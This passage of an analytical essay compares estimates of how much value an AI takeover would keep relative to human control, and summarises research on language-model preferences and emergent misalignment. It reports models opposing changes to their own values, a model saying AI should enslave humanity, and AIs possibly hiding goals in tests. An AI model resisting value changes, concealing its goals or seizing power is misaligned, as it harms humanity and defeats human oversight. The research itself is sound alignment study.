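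Whether AI takeover ranks above or below rule by one human affects the retained fraction, because an aligned AI might obey a dictator. Suppose that broad human control is worth 10% of the best feasible future, AI takeover 5% and one human ruler 3%, in line with Davidson's tentative ranking. The AI future then has half the value of broad human control but 1.67 times the value of the ruler's future. If alignment has a 30% chance of leading to a single ruler and otherwise leads to broad human control, the aligned future is worth 7.9% on average and the retained fraction is 0.63. If AI takeover were worth 0.5% instead, in line with MacAskill's ranking, the fraction would be 0.06.

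People deciding whether to work on alignment may need an even narrower comparison. One of Davidson's readers suggested comparing worlds where alignment barely fails with worlds where it barely succeeds, since those are the ones extra work could change. AIs that take over after a narrow failure are more likely to have kept some human values, which would raise most people's estimates of the fraction. It could lower the estimates of people who fear a nearly aligned AI more than an indifferent one.

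## Assumptions that move the estimates most

Soares, Greenblatt and Barnett disagree mainly about how quickly value falls as an AI's goals move away from ours, and about which goals an AI in control would have. Philosophers have studied the first question mostly through argument. There are now experiments on the second, but they all involve models that haven't taken control.

### How fast value falls as goals diverge

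Yudkowsky thinks that a future without even one essential human value would lose most of its worth, whereas Greenblatt thinks that a future shaped by goals fairly close to his own would keep most of it. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill offer terms for this disagreement. They call a moral view "easygoing" if it implies that a wide range of futures come close to the best feasible one, and "fussy" if it implies that very few do. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. As a rough guide, a view is fussy if it implies less than a 1% chance of a mostly great future, assuming humanity survives but people try no harder than today to bring about whatever is best.

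Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to do almost anything that harms nobody, with no war and very little suffering. Forethought's newsletter compares a guarantee of this utopia to a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Intuitively, the utopia seems much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge this but conclude that the intuition is mistaken, and that the utopia therefore has less than 10% of the best feasible value.

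If an AI gave humans a utopia but wasted the rest of the universe, the future might keep most of its value on an easygoing view, but it would keep almost none on a fussy one.

### Value as a product of factors

The idea that value is a product of many factors also supports fussy views. Suppose the factors are how many beings exist, how good their experiences are, how free they are, how varied their lives are and how well society treats digital minds. A future that scores 60% on each of these five has only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the ideal value. The two authors compare this with a person whose life is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person's wellbeing may be closer to the median than to that of people with the best lives.

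The model supports low estimates for AI. If an AI matched humans on four factors but scored 10% on the fifth, its future would have 1.3% of the ideal value, a retained fraction of one sixth. If it scored 30% on all five, the fraction would be about 0.03. The fraction is zero if good experience is one of the factors and the AI's world contains none, which Soares considers likely.

But the model also lowers the value of the human future, which reaches only 8% of the ideal in this example. Mistakes that both futures share don't change the retained fraction, so a long list of ways to fail supports a low fraction only if the AI would fail more often or more badly than humans would.

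Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a toy version where each of the five scores is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future then has about 3% of the ideal value, and even the best one in a thousand has only about 48%. They don't apply this to AI, but if an AI's scores are random in this way and humans score 60% on everything, the AI's future is worth a surprisingly high 40% of the human one on average (0.031 ÷ 0.078). The median AI future is worth only about 12% of the human one.

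These figures assume that the scores are independent. If a single fact about the AI, such as whether it cares about the experiences of others, determined all five scores, the average AI future would have a sixth of the ideal value instead of a thirty-second, because an AI that did well on one factor would do well on all of them. A single shared cause seems to describe an AI's goals better than five separate draws, though nobody knows how the scores would be distributed. The product model shows how a pleasant future can fall far short of the best one, but it can't show how much less valuable an AI-controlled future would be than a human-controlled one.

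### Which moral views are fussy

Total utilitarianism is what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a linear view, meaning that doubling the available resources doubles the value they can produce. Linear views are fussy partly because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

If the best arrangement of matter is far better than nearly all the others, the resources must also go to almost exactly the right use. The direct evidence for such a large gap is thin. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell and Fyodor Dostoevsky on moments of ecstasy worth years of ordinary life, but admit that both were probably exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but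 memories of human experiences don't show how much engineered ones could differ. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument from uncertainty is better. If there is some chance that the best experiences are thousands of times better than good ones, it has a large effect on the average.

A view with an upper limit on value can be about as hard to satisfy as a linear one. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilizations, ours can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that eventually flattens out is almost straight.

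The remaining possibility is a limit on the difference that humanity itself makes, low enough that a common-sense utopia would reach more than half of it. Such a view could limit the totals of good and bad things separately and then combine them, or it could subtract the bad from the good and then limit the result. The table compares an AI future with a human one under each method. In the AI future, people live in a utopia without suffering around the Sun, and lifeless objects fill the rest of the universe. In the human future, people make the best use of all 10²² reachable stars except one, which is full of misery. Values are shares of the best feasible future, and good and bad things count equally.

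| Moral view | AI future | Human future |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |
| Separate limits on good and bad | At least 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| One limit on the net total | At least 0.5 | Almost 1 |

The human column follows Moorhouse and MacAskill's reasoning, and the AI column extends it. With separate limits, the AI future is better than the human one, because a single star's worth of suffering cancels most of the good that 10²² stars can produce. The AI future would lose this advantage if the AI's workers suffered.

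Only the last view is reliably easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. On this view, if millions of galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out millions of galaxies of happiness, adding one happy solar system would raise the future from no better than extinction to mostly great. Views that limit the value of humanity's own contribution can also rank one option above another that has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value. These are serious objections, but rejecting the view means accepting that a guaranteed utopia is worse than a gamble with a 90% risk of extinction, which is also hard to believe.

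Someone unsure which view is right has to decide how much weight to give each. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a person gives equal credence to a linear view that values the utopia at 0.0001 and two bounded views that value it at 0.8. If the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views, the utopia is worth 0.53 on average. If that difference counts 100 times as much on the linear view (an invented figure), the utopia is worth about 0.016.

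Moorhouse and MacAskill favor giving the linear view more weight. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If all three views were assigned equal stakes, this discovery would have cut the linear view's influence on ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it had been, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call absurd. If an AI spared our solar system and wasted the rest, the choice of how to weigh the views could by itself change the fraction of value retained from about a half to almost zero.

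### What language models choose

The most direct evidence about what AI systems prefer comes from making them choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each question presented two events and asked which one the model would prefer, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked the questions in both orders and then gave each event an average score μ and a spread σ, so that

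probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model's preferences are coherent to the extent that one set of scores predicts its choices.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest gave circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Different models' scores also became more alike as the models got larger, possibly because developers train them on overlapping data. If that trend held for much more capable systems, it might matter less which company's AI took control.

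GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were strongly averse to gaining power through physical force, which makes a takeover less likely, though some capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, which could make a takeover more likely.

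To calculate the exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each good, with the value of N units equal to a × ln(N) + b. On this curve, going from a thousand lives to a million adds as much value as going from a million to a billion. An AI that really valued lives this way would see little reason to fill distant galaxies with people, even if it were kind to everyone on Earth. Extending the curve to that scale is a guess, but it shows how an AI with ordinary-looking preferences could still waste most of the cosmos, if value grows in proportion to the number of lives.

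Later experiments suggest that the measured preferences depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested five models on 50 outcomes, presenting the choices either plainly or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The overall ranking was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, but the exchange rate between two outcomes was typically 2.47 times as high in the highest setting as in the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for none of the regions when writing a news article or Reddit post, or when asked plainly. Preferences about human life and self-preservation, which are the most relevant to a takeover, were among the least stable.

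The preferences also don't seem to motivate the models much. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences, with fitted scores that predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do their best produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so they had room to improve.

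The models did respond to plainly harmful outcomes. When winning would fund a harmful cause, judges preferred their work over work written with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this looks more like trained reluctance than a goal the models would pursue on their own. A model could also care about an outcome without believing that a fictional sponsor would deliver it. Still, the results make it hard to treat a table of a model's preferences as a prediction of what it would do with the universe. They also weaken any inference from an AI's good conduct in conversation to its long-term goals, including Davidson's favorable comparison of models with people.

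### Broad misalignment after narrow training

Another set of experiments shows how easily training can change a model's apparent values. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect they call emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the retrained model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity.

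The apparent motive behind the code mattered. In *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier version of the paper, the broader misalignment did not appear when the researchers gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. The model seems to learn something about the kind of character who would write such code, as well as how to write it.

The experiments in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) support this explanation. The paper identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before the bad training and were affected by all four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Blocking these directions during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Strengthening them in a model that had received no bad training raised it to as much as 45.4%.

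This matters for the value of an AI future because the bad behavior seems to come from a character the model could already play, probably one learned from human writing. Such an AI would be more like a villain in a story than a paperclip maximizer. A villain's goals, like those of a nearly aligned AI, are about people, so they might overlap more with ours but also cause more suffering.

The size of the effect varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training. For each behavior, they calculated

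shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

so a model that went from misbehaving 40% of the time to 70% would have a shift of 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size.

Neither extreme is easy to interpret. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The training method may have had little effect on Qwen because of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues also ran each combination of model and dataset only once.

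A single misalignment score can hide large differences between models. In one study, among pairs of retrained models with identical scores on the eight questions researchers usually ask, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. One model might have become more deceptive and another more discriminatory. An AI that lies to stay in power and one that despises certain groups could use the resources they controlled very differently, even if a standard test rated them equally misaligned.

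### From present models to one that has taken over

All these experiments used current models, which were not selected for having seized power. The AIs that take over may be unusual, so the average preferences of a group of models may not predict theirs well.

The experiments also asked about lives, money, policies and everyday tasks rather than what to do with a billion galaxies. None of the models had time to reflect on its values, or to copy and alter itself. A capable model might also hide its goals in a test. More useful evidence would come from letting many models run a simulated society, selecting those that tried to take control of it, and studying how they used the resources they gained, though the models might know that the society was a simulation.

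We can't tell from the existing results whether the retained fraction is closer to 0.01 or to Greenblatt's one-sixth. But the results make it harder to be confident that developers will get the values they intend, since training on one narrow task can change a model's behavior on many others.

### Combining the two assumptions

A simple calculation shows how much the estimates depend on these assumptions. It multiplies the chance that the AI's world contains minds whose lives are valuable by the overlap in goals, meaning how good such a world would be compared with the aligned future. For example, if an AI world with valuable minds would achieve 3% of the best feasible value and the aligned future 9%, the overlap is a third. The inputs in the table below are invented for illustration, and none of the people discussed here calculated their estimates this way.

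| Chance of valuable minds | Overlap 0.02 | Overlap 1/3 | Overlap 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 95% | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

The result is near zero whenever either input is tiny. Someone who thinks, like Soares, that most superintelligences would feel nothing can get a near-zero result from the top row, and someone who thinks value is fragile can get one from the left column. A 50% chance of valuable minds and an overlap of one third give about one sixth. A 17.5% chance and an overlap of 0.95 give about the same result, but they are closer to describing a world where most AIs are worthless and a few are nearly as good as we are.

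For an unaligned AI's future to be worth nearly as much as a human one, it must be very likely to contain valuable minds and be about as good as the human one when it does, or the AI must use resources better than humans would. If the chance of valuable minds is 50%, the AI's world would have to be twice as good as the human one whenever it contained them. Barnett expects AIs to be conscious and thinks they might be more utilitarian than people, so he can reach parity either way.

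The calculation leaves out acausal trade and futures worse than nothing. Both of its inputs depend on the moral view as well as on the AI. A hedonist would put an unconscious paperclip maximizer in the top row, while a preference utilitarian might put it in the bottom row. Even there, with an overlap of 0.02, its future would keep only 2% of the value.

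## How wide the spread of judgments is

Most of the published figures come from individuals who each framed the question in their own way. The closest thing to a shared question is the sixth and last premise of Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. The first five premises describe how AI systems could permanently disempower almost all of humanity by 2070. The sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, which he defines loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilization could realistically reach. Assuming the first five premises are true, he gave the sixth a 95% probability, but added that he hadn't thought about it very much.

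### The invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, invited others to review the report and give their own probabilities. Their answers are in Carlsmith's post *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The last column below gives each person's probability that the whole scenario happens by 2070.

| Reviewer | Disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe | All six premises are true |
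|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 98% | 65% |
| Nanda | 98% | 9% |
| Thorstad | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Lifland | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith (author) | 95% | 5%, later above 10% |
| Levinstein | 90% | 12% |
| Tarsney | 80% | 3.5% |
| Garfinkel | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
| Soares | No separate answer | Above 77% |
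| Wallace | No answer | 2% |

The computer scientist may have misread the premise. Without that answer, the median estimate among the nine remaining reviewers is 90%, close to Carlsmith's own figure.

People's views on this premise, that an AI takeover would be terrible, have little to do with how worried they are about AI. Kokotajlo and Thorstad both gave it a 98% probability, although Kokotajlo thinks the whole scenario is more likely than not and Thorstad puts it at about one in five million.

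In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) gives the lowest clear answer, 50%, and the fullest explanation, though he calls himself less steeped in the AI debate than others. He thinks people would fight hard against an AI with really bad goals and would probably win, so the AIs that succeed would mostly be ones people hadn't bothered to stop. His example is an AI that maximizes GDP, properly understood, but neglects opera. He compares rule by such an AI to a disfavored political party winning power, and thinks it might do better than present society because it would be more likely to settle space. He also thinks an AI could well have better values than we do. He argues that evolution, though a crude process, produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and he sees no reason why AI training couldn't do the same.

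Greenblatt draws the opposite conclusion, that an AI that seizes power is probably seriously misaligned. Either inference could be right. If takeovers are easy to stop, the AIs that succeed will mostly be ones people could tolerate, but if takeovers are hard to stop, success is no evidence of whether people would have tolerated them.

In his replies to the review, Carlsmith expects that in most scenarios where people lose control to AI, they wanted to keep it and couldn't. He also suspects that GDP tracks human welfare today only because nobody optimizes for GDP that strongly, and that an AI maximizing it would break the link. He expects AIs to have goals unrelated to what we care about, rather than evil ones, and asks whether anyone thinks a system trained to maximize clicks on a website would end up with something like human morality. But he grants that enough pessimism about humanity would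 make losing control matter less.

Aschenbrenner's 50% also answers a slightly different question, because he mostly left mild disempowerment out of his answer to the fifth premise. He says that counting it there would have lowered his answer to the sixth.

### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later recommended a contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review the report. Their combined estimate for the sixth premise was 40% (Carlsmith, *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, 2023). Replacing Carlsmith's own 95% with that number would lower his original 5% estimate for the whole scenario to about 2%.

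A large split lies behind the 40%. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters gave their answers working alone. Leaving out one who gave two answers, their median was 76.5%. The ten whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts had a median of 20%, while the other ten had a median of 96.5%. Eight of the non-experts answered 75% or more, compared with three of the AI experts.

AI experts may have a better idea of what an AI in power would do, but some of the low answers look like mistakes. One AI expert gave 10% for the sixth premise given the other five, and 15% for all six together. The second number can't be higher than the first. Three others answered 6% or less for the sixth premise. They may have been giving the probability that the whole scenario happens, which many people would find a more natural question.

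After the first round, the superforecasters discussed the questions on a shared platform, and others joined them. The 40% is the median of everyone's last forecast in May 2023. The fall from 76.5% could therefore come from persuasion, the newcomers or both.

Carlsmith wasn't inclined to defer to the lower number, because he regards the premise as largely a matter of ethics. Forecasting skill may not help much here, since superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that events eventually settle. The form sent to his original reviewers explained a probability as a choice between bets. Someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on a chosen face than if the event happens. Nobody could settle such a bet on the sixth premise, because two people who watched the same AI civilization for a million years could still disagree about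 whether it was a catastrophe.

### What a probability of catastrophe bounds

A 95% probability that the loss would be catastrophic doesn't mean that 95% of the value would be lost. It only limits how much value the AI future could keep on average, and then only if "drastic" has a definite meaning. Let t be the highest retained fraction that still counts as a catastrophe, and p the probability that the AI future falls at or below it. If every possible future keeps between none and all of the value, then

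(1 − p) × t ≤ average retained fraction ≤ p × t + (1 − p)

The lower limit assumes that futures with a catastrophe retain none of their potential value and that all other futures retain barely more than t. The upper limit assumes that futures with a catastrophe retain exactly t and that all others retain their full value.

| Probability of catastrophe | If keeping 10% or less is a catastrophe | If keeping 50% or less is a catastrophe |
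|---|---|---|
| 98% (Kokotajlo, Nanda, Thorstad) | 0.002 to 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.51 |
| 95% (Carlsmith) | 0.005 to 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.53 |
| 50% (Aschenbrenner) | 0.05 to 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 40% (superforecasters, 2023) | 0.06 to 0.64 | 0.30 to 0.80 |

Carlsmith's 95% is therefore compatible with an average close to zero, and also with one of about a half if he counts losing half the value as a drastic loss. The superforecasters' 40% rules out an average near zero, provided that no future is worse than nothing. If the AI could make the future far worse than an empty universe, the average has no lower limit. It also has no upper limit for someone like Aschenbrenner, who thinks an AI might do better than humans.

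The same average fraction of value retained can also go with very different probabilities of catastrophe. Christiano's average of 25% would mean a 75% probability if a quarter of unaligned AIs kept all of the future's value and the rest kept none. If every unaligned AI kept a quarter of the value, the probability would be 0% or 100%, depending on whether losing three quarters counts as drastic.

### Smaller polls

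The smaller polls are even harder to convert into estimates of value. Barnett's poll of his Twitter followers can show how common an attitude is among them, but it is little evidence of how good a future controlled by unaligned AI would be.

Readers could enter their own probabilities under Soares's 2022 essay. One said their own answers were wrong unless rescaled to add up to 1, so a simple average of such entries would mislead. Another thought people might align superintelligence and then deploy it unwisely, with everyone following short-sighted incentives "off a cliff", which roughly halved this reader's odds of a good human outcome. Halving the value of the aligned future doubles the retained fraction, so someone who accepted the rest of Soares's table would put the limit at about 0.02 instead of 0.01.

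In the Effective Altruism Forum's Existential Choices Debate Week in 2025, participants voted on whether it is better, on the margin, to reduce the chance of extinction or to increase the value of futures in which we survive. A vote depends on how much good extra work could do and on what humans would make of the future, so we can't infer from it what the voter thinks an AI would do with the universe.

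### The estimates together

The next table collects the figures and rankings. Unless the second column gives a different comparison, the retained fraction is the value of the AI future divided by the value of the aligned one, with an unused universe counted as zero. An empty cell means that any conversion would be a guess. The attributions to Greenblatt and Dai, in the discussion under Neyman's question, are probable but not certain.

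| Who and when | Comparison | Figure or ranking | Retained fraction | Stated or derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2009 | Future without detailed human values | "almost nothing of worth" | Near 0 | Derived |
| Soares, 2022 | Misaligned AI with the ideal future | "~0" for each good outcome | At most about 0.01 | Derived |
| MacAskill, 2025 | Misaligned takeover with the best feasible future | Roughly zero value | About 0 | Stated |
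| Neyman, later quick take | Takeover with an extremely good future | No value, as a simplification | 0 | Stated |
| Christiano, 2021 interview | Worst alignment failures with humanity's full potential | Loses close to 100% | Just above 0 | Derived |
| Christiano, 2021 interview | All futures, given the risk of misalignment | 10% or 20% worse in expectation | | |
| Forum participant | AIs that take over with human control | 10–30% of the value | 0.10 to 0.30 | Stated |
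| Greenblatt, 2024 | AI control and human control, each with his own control | "more like 1⁄9 of the value" for AI | 0.17, or 0.33 if humans keep only a third | Derived |
| Christiano, 2018 post | Unaligned AI with aligned AI | Recovers 25% of the lost value | 0.25 | Stated |
| Christiano, 80,000 Hours interview | AI left to itself with humans | "half as good" | 0.5 | Stated |
| Barnett, 2024 | Unaligned with aligned AI, for total utilitarians | Alignment "plausibly approximately neutral" | Around 1 | Derived |
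| Dai, 2024 | Misaligned AI with an unused universe | Negative expected value | Below 0 | Derived |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | AI control with no spacefaring civilization from Earth | AI probably somewhat worse | Below 0, if that is the zero point | Derived |
| Reader of Christiano's 2018 post | Worthless expansionist AI with nuclear extinction, if aliens are likely | "much worse than blowing ourselves up with nukes" | Below 0, if that is the zero point | Derived |
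| Kokotajlo, 2018 | Paperclip maximizer with nuclear extinction | Could be much worse | | |
| Davidson, 2025 | AI takeover with human takeover | Leaning toward AI being "less bad" | | |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Disempowerment with humanity's realistic futures | 95% likely to be catastrophic | | |
| Carlsmith's reviewers | The same | 50% to 98%, apart from one probable misreading | | |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | The same | 40% | | |

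Shiller isn't in the table because the artificial successors he favors wouldn't be unaligned.

### How much of the gap is definition

The positive estimates range from Soares's, which is at most 0.01, to Barnett's, which is about 1, so they span at least two orders of magnitude. Soares's fraction could be as low as about 0.0002, which would make the gap almost four orders of magnitude. Several others put the fraction at about zero, and if that means exactly zero, the spread in orders of magnitude is infinite.

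The figures between these extremes are much closer together. The forum participant's range, Greenblatt's one sixth or one third, and Christiano's 25% and "half as good" all lie between 0.1 and 0.5. For many decisions, the differences among them matter less than whether the true value is near any of them.

Some differences in the table come only from definitions. Greenblatt, for example, has one positive and one negative fraction because the two entries use different zero points. Some of the other positive estimates might also turn negative if they were measured relative to a universe without us.

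A fraction can also change severalfold depending on which human future it is measured against. If MacAskill's 5–10% is used as the value of the human future, Soares's limit of 0.01 becomes 0.1–0.2, which is in the same range as Greenblatt's figure. But this combines estimates from people who disagree about how good a human future would be. For example, dividing Greenblatt's one ninth by MacAskill's 10% gives a fraction of 1.1, which neither of them believes.

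Using the same definitions doesn't always bring the estimates closer. Greenblatt also starts by measuring the AI against a future directed by his own values, and on that scale he values it at 0.11, at least eleven times as much as Soares allows. Soares's class of misaligned AIs is broader than Greenblatt's and should include more with nearly the right goals, so comparing the same AIs would probably widen the gap.

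One of Soares's readers suspected that the question was circular, since a misaligned AI is bad by definition. Another replied that people would mostly agree about the value of a successfully aligned future once they agreed on what words like "ideally" mean, but would still disagree about misaligned AI, because it can be bad to many different degrees.

Barnett's figure partly reflects his definitions, since he has milder AIs in mind than most of the others do and limits his claim to total utilitarians. But even if he and Soares considered the same AIs under the same moral view, they would still disagree about whether those AIs would be conscious. Dai and Greenblatt were discussing the same AIs in the same thread, and Dai's answer was negative partly because he gives suffering more weight. Better evidence about AI might not resolve that disagreement about values.

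### Who gave these answers

The table's 19 rows represent far fewer independent opinions. Four rows are Christiano's, and his convertible figures range from just above zero to a half. Differences in wording and in the kind of failure he had in mind may explain much of that range, but one careful person's answers can still vary about as much as different people's.

Many of the others know one another's work well or were answering each other directly. Greenblatt replied to Barnett's essay, which quotes Christiano, and Dai replied to Greenblatt. Carlsmith's report thanks Christiano, Davidson, Soares and Yudkowsky for early input, and Soares and Kokotajlo also reviewed it. Carlsmith warns that he mostly discusses these questions with friends and colleagues who are unusually concerned about AI risk, and he expects this to affect his judgment in ways he can't fully correct. He says he is also selected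 for this concern, since he chose to write the report and to work at Open Philanthropy.

The people in the table disagree despite their shared background, but that background probably limits which questions come up. Nearly all of them think about value in terms of the whole reachable universe, and many are sympathetic to adding up welfare across it. People who think mainly of the duties we owe to one another, or who find the idea of a galaxy's value meaningless, would have little reason to write down a fraction. Their absence makes the answers look more comparable than they would in a broader group.

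The table also overrepresents people who are willing to give a number. Most people who answered Neyman didn't give one, and one participant in the discussion of MacAskill's essays shared his pessimism but was reluctant to quantify it. People with strong views also have more reason to write an essay than people who have no idea, so the table may contain too many estimates near zero and near parity and too few that amount to "I can't say".

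Good Judgment approached the superforecasters, who didn't have to hold an opinion beforehand, so their answers partly test whether the disagreement comes from who chooses to write forum posts. The answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Misreadings probably explain some of the lowest, but even those between 20% and 100% are spread widely, so self-selection doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Four of the ten AI experts declined to make their reviews public, and their answers (6%, 50%, 95% and 98%) were as scattered as everyone else's.

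Few of these writers claim much confidence in their numbers. Christiano gave 25% but allowed a range from zero to above 90%, which covers nearly all the positive fractions in the table. Carlsmith's estimate for his whole argument varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. If everyone gave new estimates next month, some rows in the middle of the table might well change places.
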